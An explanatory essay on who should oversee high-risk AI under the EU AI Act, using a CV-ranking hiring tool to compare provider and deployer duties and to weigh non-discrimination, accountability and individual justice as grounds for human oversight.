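# Who should oversee high-risk AI, and on what grounds of fairness

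## High-risk AI, human oversight and the parties involved

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it, interpret its output and, where needed, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which are subject to strict rules because of how they are used, for example in hiring, credit or policing, or as a safety component of a product. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It divides the duty of oversight among the company that makes a system, the organisation that uses it and the people whom that organisation appoints. Who should hold the duty is partly a question of fairness, both in preventing discrimination and in making someone answerable for the outcome.

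### A CV-ranking tool and the people around it

For example, a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own name. The tool compares each CV with the job description and with data on past hires, then returns a score for every applicant and a ranked list. An employer buys the tool. One of the employer's recruiters opens the CVs near the top of the list, and perhaps a few from further down, and decides whom to invite to an interview.

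The software company is the provider, which the Act defines as a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 2 of the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the appointed overseer, the natural person (a human being rather than a company) whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The Act has no single noun for this role. An employer could instead assign a manager who checks how several recruiters use the tool, but in this example the recruiter who reads the list also oversees the system. The applicants are the affected persons, people about whom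 someone makes a decision with the system's help. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, supervise the provider and the deployer.

Under Article 25(1), an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition would cover an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs when the chatbot's maker had clearly ruled out such uses. The maker then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. Since the 2026 amendments, the maker must normally help the new provider with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker had clearly specified that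 its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk, both explained in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first, based on product safety, covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples.

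The second route depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list is closed, so an AI system that an employer uses for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk merely because it relates to employment. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

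The CV-ranking tool falls under the second route. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission justifies this on the grounds that recruitment is a person's main way into the labour market, and that a recruiter knows a good deal about the job and the candidate while an applicant knows much less.

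Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider makes the assessment before it sells the system, and regulators can check it. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising shows the product ranking candidates. It also cannot avoid it by splitting the tool into parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, another compares them and a third produces the shortlist, the Commission treats the combination as a single system, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

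Article 6(3) does contain an exit, which the Commission calls a filter. The provider may take a system out of the high-risk class, on its own assessment, if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that someone has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
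- perform a task that prepares for an assessment.

The reason for all four is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. Software that converts CVs into a common file format, or files degrees under standard headings, can qualify. The ranking tool cannot, because in the Commission's reading, giving data a score or a rank goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific evaluation of a case goes beyond preparation. Even without that reading, the tool could not use the filter, because a separate rule excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work.

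The recruiter's presence makes almost no difference to whether the tool is classed as high-risk, even though the tool only recommends and a person decides. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose or the area for which a system is intended, and so "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The type and degree of human involvement can count as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work, but a provider cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring that a person take part. Human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk, so it would be odd if promising it removed the classification.

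One of the Commission's worked examples, a job-matching system, is close to the tool described above. It produces scores, rankings such as a "top 5", and labels such as "high fit", and recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations. The system is still high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input to the decision and could, for instance, push candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities down the list. It is enough that a system appreciably influences the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job. In another example, software for background checks labels some applicants "high risk". Human review is formally part of the procedure, but an employer with many applications may exclude these applicants before a caseworker opens their files.

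The European Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Its service-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July as the end of the consultation and in September still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

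### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. It regulates how the system is designed and supplied, so the duty falls first on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The 2026 amendments did not change its wording.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This expressly includes the human-machine interface, so for the CV-ranking tool the law also regulates the screen on which the recruiter sees the list.

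Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of those rights. The aim covers risks from both proper use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which might include an employer ignoring the provider's instructions and rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and the quality of training data.

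Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Before selling the system, the provider can identify measures and build them in, where this is technically feasible, or identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out. The software company might program the tool to hide its score until the recruiter has recorded a view of the CV. It might instead tell the employer, in the instructions for use, to have a second recruiter read a sample of low-ranked CVs every month. The Act allows either type or both, so a provider may leave all the measures to the deployer where that is proportionate to the risk.

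Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the recruiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Knowing that the tool handles foreign degrees badly; noticing that this month's top twenty are nearly all men |
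| (b) | Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output | Remembering that first place on the list is a recommendation |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available | Knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability of success or a count of matching keywords |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inviting the applicant in sixtieth place, or filling one vacancy without the tool |
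| (e) | Intervene in the operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Halting the tool before it sends out automatic rejections |

The paragraph obliges the provider to make these things possible but does not order the recruiter to do any of them. An override, the fourth ability, is a person's decision to disregard or reverse the system's output. The recruiter may bring in someone whom the tool ranked low or turn down someone whom it ranked high.

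The second ability concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the recruiter would have invited an applicant after reading the CV alone, but sees that the tool ranked the applicant fortieth, skims the CV and moves on. This is automation bias if the rank gave no good reason for the change of mind. Article 14 mentions the danger in particular for systems that, like the CV-ranking tool, provide information or recommendations for decisions people make.

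Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by matching faces against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not require a check by a second person when AI is used in hiring.

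### Article 26: the employer appoints the overseer

The provider can make a tool that people can oversee, but it does not employ the recruiter. The deployer's duties are in Article 26. Its second paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the employer, this means choosing someone who understands recruitment and the tool, training that person to use it, and giving them real power to depart from the ranking. Support could include time to read the CVs, but the Act does not specify what support consists of or set a minimum number of overseers or hours of training.

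Article 26(3) leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law in place, so an employer that has appointed a competent recruiter must still comply with equality and labour law. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. For example, the software company can tell the employer that someone should review low-ranked CVs, but the employer decides which member of staff does it and how it fits into the working week. Article 26(1) limits that freedom by requiring the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions.

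The employer's other duties under Article 26 would give an overseer much of what they would work with. The employer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and it must monitor how the tool operates. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk in the Act's sense, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend use. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Before using a high-risk system on people already at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

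Article 4 sets a more general duty on staff knowledge for providers and deployers of all AI systems. As amended, it requires them to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" among the staff who operate and use AI for them, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the person who oversees a high-risk system will still need the necessary competence.

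Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives the applicant a right not to face a decision made purely by automated means, such as profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the applicant's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The AI Act leaves this right in place, so a ranking tool that rejected applicants with no recruiter involved could fall under both laws.

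### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. The CV-ranking tool belongs to Annex III, so the duties will apply to the software company and the employer from 2 December 2027.

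Even then, the duties will not apply to every tool in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the date the first unit went on the market is the one that counts. If the software company lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model after that date without the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

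The amendments could also change which requirements apply to products under Annex I. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it may limit the application of particular requirements, including Article 14. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26 or the requirements for systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III.

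The EU postponed the duties largely because the supporting material was late. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and once they are officially referenced, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These will have to cover both designing systems for oversight and appointing overseers.

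## Non-discrimination and accountability as grounds for oversight

The AI Act does not explain why people are suited to oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, reviewed the legal, ethical and technical literature for links between human oversight and fairness. They found three claims: people can counteract bias in AI systems, bear liability where a system cannot, and bring empathy to a decision. The first is the non-discrimination ground for oversight and the second is the accountability ground. The difference affects who should hold the duty of oversight, because a party can be well placed to find bias but badly placed to answer for a decision, or the reverse.

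### Non-discrimination

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Recital 27 of the AI Act addresses AI specifically but is legally weaker, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. It lists seven non-binding ethical principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". According to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Act, this principle includes promoting equal access and gender equality, and avoiding discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that EU or national law prohibits.

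The non-discrimination ground can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A high-risk AI system can treat people unequally without justification, even after its provider has tested it.
2. Affected persons have a right to equal treatment.
3. A person who oversees the system will notice the unjustified treatment.
4. That person will correct it without adding unfairness of their own.

If all four premises are true, affected persons are owed oversight, and the duty should go to whoever is best placed to notice and correct the unfairness. Few people dispute the first premise, and the Charter supplies the second. Laws and policy papers tend to take the third and fourth for granted. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, point out that human oversight works only if people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are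 sceptical of leaving decisions about people to machines, but they also write that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether overseers reduce discrimination.

Oversight also depends on what the overseer is looking for. Computer scientists have proposed many measures of fairness, most of which fall into two families. Group fairness compares results between groups, such as women and men. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task receive similar results.

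Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the CV-ranking tool shortlists 20 of the men and 5 of the women. The tool has selected 20% of the men and 10% of the women, so it fails the simplest group measure of fairness, statistical parity, which requires equal proportions. Now suppose 40 of the men and 10 of the women would do the job well, and everyone on the shortlist is one of them. The tool has shortlisted half of the good candidates in each group, so it satisfies another group measure, equality of opportunity, which requires that good candidates have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to.

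Individual fairness requires a way to decide who is similar to whom. In the original version, which Dwork and other computer scientists proposed in 2012, someone defines a distance between applicants based on, for example, their skills and experience. Any two applicants who are close enough must get the same result. There is no agreed way to define this distance, a difficulty the researchers acknowledged.

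Individual and group fairness can appear to conflict. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who finds that its model favours men and adjusts it. A man who then misses out on an interview complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications. The employer seems to have achieved group fairness by sacrificing individual fairness.

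Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group measures of fairness comes from unstated assumptions about what makes two people similar, not from a deep difference in principle. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, an employer could reasonably consider that applicant stronger. Binns also describes a college that concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college could then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. An individual measure built this way corrects for the same disadvantage as a group measure would, but the college must first decide which injustices it believes have affected the scores.

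Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the Act for calling on people to avoid discriminatory impacts without setting any fairness metric. This leaves those who oversee AI to decide which differences count as discrimination. A recruiter told to prevent discrimination would need to know this, and a software company that sells to hundreds of employers may know little about the disadvantages that applicants face in one town or trade.

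The recruiter would also need the right evidence. Someone who reads CVs one at a time may notice that the tool marked a woman down for a gap during maternity leave, but only someone with the totals can see the difference between 20% and 10%. Even totals can mislead. As Binns notes, separate checks by gender and by race can miss unfairness to people in both disadvantaged groups, such as Black women. Premise 3 therefore contains two claims, one about spotting an injustice in a single case and one about spotting a pattern, and a person could be good at the first but have no means of doing the second.

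### Accountability

Recital 27 also lists accountability among its seven principles, but unlike the other six it receives no definition there. Corrêa and colleagues describe it as the responsibility of those involved to justify their decisions and answer for the impact of their systems, with liability when the outcome is unfair. It helps to separate this into four parts:

- a duty, which tells the party what it must do and lets others see when it has failed;
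- control over the outcome, meaning that the party knows the relevant facts and can change the result;
- an obligation to explain the decision to the affected person, a regulator or a court;
- consequences with redress, meaning that the party bears a cost for its failure and the affected person obtains a remedy, such as compensation or a new decision.

The duty to check a decision, control over it, and the obligation to explain it can easily fall to different people. An employer might tell a recruiter to check every shortlist but forbid any change without a manager's approval. The software company controls how the tool scores a CV, but it may never have to explain a rejection to the applicant.

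The second part is on the list because it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not influence. The philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from this principle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In Matthias's account, holding someone responsible means expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or regarding them as a proper object of reactions such as resentment and praise. This is fair only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives to choose from.

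With ordinary products, the principle divides responsibility fairly clearly between maker and user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. With a more complicated machine, the operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and this transfers control, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

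Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. One example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Nobody had enough control over the delay to deserve blame for it, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

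Human oversight, in which someone checks the machine's results and takes responsibility for them, cannot always close the gap. Matthias considered this approach in a footnote and called it "the trivial solution". The example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, Matthias argued, nobody would need the machine. Supervision also fails when the machine has more information than its operator or works too fast for a person to follow.

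The objection has some force in the case of the CV-ranking tool. An employer buys the tool because reading a thousand CVs takes too long, and it would save little time if a recruiter still had to read them all carefully. But a recruiter can read a sample, or concentrate on applicants near the cut-off, and the employer, unlike the patients in the rural clinic, has an expert available. The argument in the footnote rules out requiring someone to repeat all of the machine's work, but not more limited oversight.

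The gap is also limited to particular results that nobody could foresee. Someone still chose to sell the system, and someone else chose to use it. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. Similarly, a software company that knows its tool misjudges a certain share of foreign degrees can be held responsible for selling it with that flaw, even if it cannot predict which applicants will be harmed. Matthias replies that a performance statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. This is true of blame for a single error, but it is a less convincing defence of a company that knew the error rate and could have lowered it.

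Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the last of which concerns people's awareness of their duties before anything goes wrong. The division is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave another open. Under strict liability, for example, a party must pay for harm even if nobody was at fault, so a victim can be compensated but may still receive no explanation.

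The accountability ground adds a legal claim to Matthias's moral one. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property and appear in court. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. The Act's definitions, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, describe providers and deployers as natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies or other bodies, and an AI system as "machine-based". Corrêa and colleagues write that liability serves to repair the harm to the victim and to deter people from breaking the rules. Ordering the ranking tool to pay damages would achieve neither, because the tool has no money and cannot be deterred.

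The full argument then runs as follows:

1. When a decision wrongs someone, somebody should answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer, because it has no legal personality and consequences do not deter it.
3. So a natural or legal person must answer.
4. It is fair to make a person answer only if they had enough control over the outcome.
5. Oversight gives a person that control.

The third step shows only that some person must answer, which is a weaker conclusion than people sometimes assume. That person could be the employer, which is also a legal person and can usually pay more than the recruiter can. Corrêa and colleagues allow for this by writing of "individuals or legal entities". Holding a named human being liable requires a further reason. The fifth premise is implicit in this ground. If oversight gives the recruiter no real control, appointing the recruiter as overseer satisfies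 the third step but violates the fourth, and the recruiter takes the blame for the tool.

### Empathy and individual justice

Corrêa and colleagues' third claim is that people can understand the feelings and circumstances of someone affected by a decision. In one of their examples, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. A considerate manager might offer more time, while a system that measures only output would flag poor performance and could trigger a penalty. In another, a teacher talks to a student with falling marks and discovers an undiagnosed learning disability.

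They treat empathy as distinct from fairness but able to lead to fairer results. Empathy can also make results less fair. A recruiter may find it easier to sympathise with an applicant whose life resembles their own, which is one way discrimination arises.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) makes a related argument that does not depend on feeling. Binns argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns reasons, as in the earlier article, that a trained model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, because they resemble people in its data. This is true even when the model satisfies individual fairness, which despite its name still sorts people into groups, only much smaller ones. A person can look beyond the features, ask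 about mitigating circumstances and decide that the usual pattern does not fit.

Individual justice, in Binns's sense, is a stronger ground for human involvement than non-discrimination, because reducing a system's bias, however far, would not give an applicant individual justice. If the aim is only to reduce bias, a sufficiently improved system could in principle do better than any recruiter, and there would then be no reason to involve one.

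The case for human oversight on grounds of individual justice faces two objections. The first is that people generalise too. A recruiter who has seen many CVs will read the next one in the light of them, so human judgment serves individual justice only to a degree. The second is that some automated systems can now take account of qualitative facts. Solove and Matsumi write that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out such facts, which changes the nature of the decision. That describes a scoring formula better than a current language model, which can read a covering letter and take account of a year spent caring for a parent. The case for individual justice now depends more on whether applicants are entitled to have a person consider their application than on what a system cannot read.

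Binns also raises the problem that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. If the recruiter opens only the CVs near the top of the list, the applicants whom the tool already favours get individual consideration, and the rest are judged on their scores alone. Those lower-ranked applicants are the most likely to need an exception, but nobody reads their CVs to look for one.

Neither idea requires a separate test for choosing the overseer, because both favour someone who knows the circumstances of the case and can depart from the system's output, and the non-discrimination ground already calls for those qualities. EU equality law also covers part of what Corrêa and colleagues call empathy, by requiring employers to make reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities.

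### Where the grounds pull apart

The first tension is between two parts of fairness, consistency and individual justice. Consistency means treating like cases alike, and the simplest way to achieve it is to give overseers less discretion, but individual justice requires giving them more. Suppose a hiring tool gives low ranks to two applicants who each have a two-year employment gap. One recruiter reads the first applicant's letter, learns that she was caring for a sick child and invites her to an interview. Another recruiter leaves the second applicant's rank unchanged. The first recruiter's override is defensible on its own, but if the second applicant had the same reason for the gap, the employer has treated like cases differently.

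Rules for the reviewers can reduce this problem. Corrêa and colleagues report that the Court of Justice, in its 2022 judgment on automated checks of air passengers' booking data, held that states must give the officials who individually review each match "clear and precise rules" to guide and support the review. An employer could similarly decide in advance which reasons justify moving someone up the list, and require recruiters to record them. As the rules become more complete, though, the recruiter works more like a second algorithm.

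The two grounds are also in tension over how many overseers there should be. Accountability favours one identifiable person or body, so that an applicant knows whom to ask for reasons and whom to sue, but several parties are better placed to find bias because each holds different evidence. The software company has its test results and may receive reports from many customers. The employer knows who applied, whom it hired and how they performed, and the recruiter sees the individual CVs.

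The 2026 amendments reflect the fact that the evidence is spread out in this way. Comparing results by ethnic origin, religion or disability usually requires sensitive personal data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended that permission to deployers, on the same strict conditions, because, according to its preamble, harmful biases can also result from what deployers do. For example, an employer might supply the tool with data on past hires who were nearly all men. The new provision, Article 4a, allows more parties to use sensitive data to look for bias, but does not make any one of them answerable for bias they miss.

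This second tension could ease if several parties looked for bias and reported it to one party accountable for the decision. This would work only if the accountable party could act on their reports. Otherwise, the software company could find a bias and the employer could be liable for it, without either being able to remove it from the tool in time.

### Two tests for choosing an overseer

A party that might oversee high-risk AI can be tested on both grounds. Non-discrimination requires that it have the data and knowledge of context to find discrimination, and the power to correct it. Accountability requires that the party with the duty of oversight also have control, give the explanations and face the consequences.

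| Ground | What the party needs | What this means for the CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination | Data | Seeing individual CVs and scores, and shortlisting rates for different groups |
| Non-discrimination | Knowledge of context | Knowing what the job requires and which disadvantages may have shaped the applicants' records |
| Non-discrimination | Power to correct | Being able to invite a low-ranked applicant, change the tool or stop using it |
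| Accountability | Duty | Having a defined task, such as checking the low-ranked CVs every month |
| Accountability | Control | Having enough information, time and authority to change the result |
| Accountability | Explanation | Having to give a rejected applicant or a regulator the reasons for the decision |
| Accountability | Consequences with redress | Bearing the cost of a failure and providing compensation or a new decision |

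Parties that each have only part of what they need to find and correct bias can still do so together. If the employer has the shortlisting rates and the software company can retrain the tool, they can remove a bias, provided that they share the information and one of them acts on it. Accountability is harder to share. An applicant might get an explanation from a recruiter with no control over the ranking, and compensation from an employer that never examined it, but no answer from anyone who could have changed the result.

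## Provider or deployer: which organisation should carry the duty

Either the software company that makes the CV-ranking tool or the employer that uses it could carry the main duty of oversight, since each can hold a legal duty and pay compensation. The case for the provider starts from its control over the tool, and the case for the deployer from its control over the people who use it and the conditions in which they work.

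### The case for the provider

Before the employer buys the tool, the software company has already decided most of what the recruiter will see and be able to do. It chooses the model and the training data, designs the screen, and sets the default threshold below which an application drops off the first page. If the screen shows a score of 62 with no reasons and offers no way to reopen a rejected application, even a diligent recruiter can do little.

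The provider can also test the tool across many customers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a provider that sets its own fairness threshold, under which the selection rate for minority groups should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If ten men and ten women apply for a job and the tool picks four of the men and three of the women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. But the gap is a single applicant, and one vacancy is not enough for the employer to tell bias from chance. If the provider collected the results of 200 such vacancies and found the same rates among 2,000 men and 2,000 women, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

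A provider can correct a fault for every customer. If a hiring tool marks applicants down for taking maternity leave, the software company can change the model once and send the new version to every employer that uses it. If the law left the problem to employers, each would have to discover it and tell its recruiters to correct for it by hand, and some would never notice it.

Similarly, EU product-safety law requires manufacturers to make a product safe before selling it. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the AI Act's focus on providers to this tradition. Legislators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

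The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already started with the provider's duties. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) point out in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions apply only once an organisation uses a system, whereas the proposal also covered development. Its recital 48 called on the provider to identify suitable oversight measures before selling the system. Where appropriate, these measures were to guarantee that the system had built-in limits it could not override. A Commission white paper of 2020 gave the example of a driverless car that stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. Similarly, a hiring tool could pass a CV to the recruiter unscored if it cannot read the format.

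Under the same recital, the provider's measures were also to guarantee that overseers had the necessary competence, training and authority. A software company can recommend this to its customers but cannot guarantee it. The final Act places the binding duty to appoint such people on the deployer.

EU compensation rules have also shifted liability towards the provider. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A rejected applicant would gain little from this, because the directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not discrimination alone.

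The economic argument for the provider comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. He argues that the law should therefore put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Having to pay gives that party a reason to prevent future accidents.

Courts had a different test for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if the cost of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

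B < P × L

A court that applies this formula has to estimate all three quantities itself. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes a test in which the court decides only which party was better placed to compare the costs and act on the result. The Federalist Society, a US lawyers' association, gives the example of a polluting factory in *best cost avoider*, its explanation of the idea. The factory is the better-placed party because it knows the most about its own operations and has the most control over them.

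Suppose 300 employers use the ranking tool, and it misjudges degrees from one country. The provider could retrain the model for €60,000. If each employer instead paid someone €2,000 to reread the affected CVs, the total would be €600,000. The provider can avoid the harm at a tenth of the cost, but it will do so only if it has something to lose otherwise.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economists who have studied AI liability tend to identify developers as the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous, or as developers come to know more than they do about how the systems work.

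These analyses address who should pay for harm, not who should oversee the system, and they leave out fault. In the Federalist Society's example, a household that was bothering nobody might have to move away from the factory if moving were cheaper than cleaning up. By the same logic, the cheapest way to avoid a bad ranking might be for applicants to rewrite their CVs to suit the tool, but few people would think it fair to hold them responsible for not doing so. The argument helps identify who can prevent discrimination at the lowest cost, but that is not enough to satisfy the accountability ground.

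The deployer can sometimes prevent harm at a lower cost than the provider. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) uses the example of a car park that admits cars by their number plates. The operator, as the deployer, should be responsible for preventing losses from drivers who get in with a fake plate.

### The case for the deployer

Some of the harm in hiring comes from how an employer uses a sound tool. Suppose 900 people apply for a job and the employer gives one recruiter four hours to check the ranking, which leaves sixteen seconds for each CV. The software company could improve the screen, but only the employer can give the recruiter another day, or the authority to invite someone whom the hiring manager would rather leave out.

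The employer must also apply the law to its own vacancy. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's 80% threshold would not bind the employer's overseer. The overseer would have to consider EU non-discrimination law to protect the applicants' fundamental rights. Courts applying that law have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics, so a shortlist could pass the provider's test and still be unlawful. The employer is more likely than the provider to know the relevant context, such as why a local group of applicants has unusual employment histories.

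Lazcoz and de Hert make the fullest argument for treating oversight as a matter of organisation. They write about the GDPR, which places most of its duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process personal data. In hiring, the controller is normally the employer. It must comply with the GDPR's principles, including fairness and accuracy, and be able to show that it does. Lazcoz and de Hert see human intervention as one of the organisational measures that keep a controller in charge of its own decisions. They argue that it "will not work without human governance", meaning training, documentation and regular checks on whether the intervention achieves anything.

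They argue for looking at the organisation partly because a single decision can't show whether someone reviewed it properly. A recruiter who agrees with the tool's ranking may have read the CV carefully and reached the same view, or may not have read it at all. But if the recruiter agreed with the tool in 998 cases out of 1,000 and spent ten seconds on each, the employer would have good reason to suspect automation bias. The employer holds those records and also sets the incentives. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a warning that people are unlikely to review a decision properly when doing so takes them or their organisation more effort than the decision seems to be worth.

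They recommend using the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before an organisation begins certain risky kinds of processing. The employer would record at what stage a person steps in and how much discretion that person has, and would keep the assessment up to date. If the employer found that its recruiters were merely approving the tool's output, it would have to try a different arrangement. If no arrangement worked, the decisions would count as solely automated, and the GDPR would prohibit them unless one of its exceptions applied.

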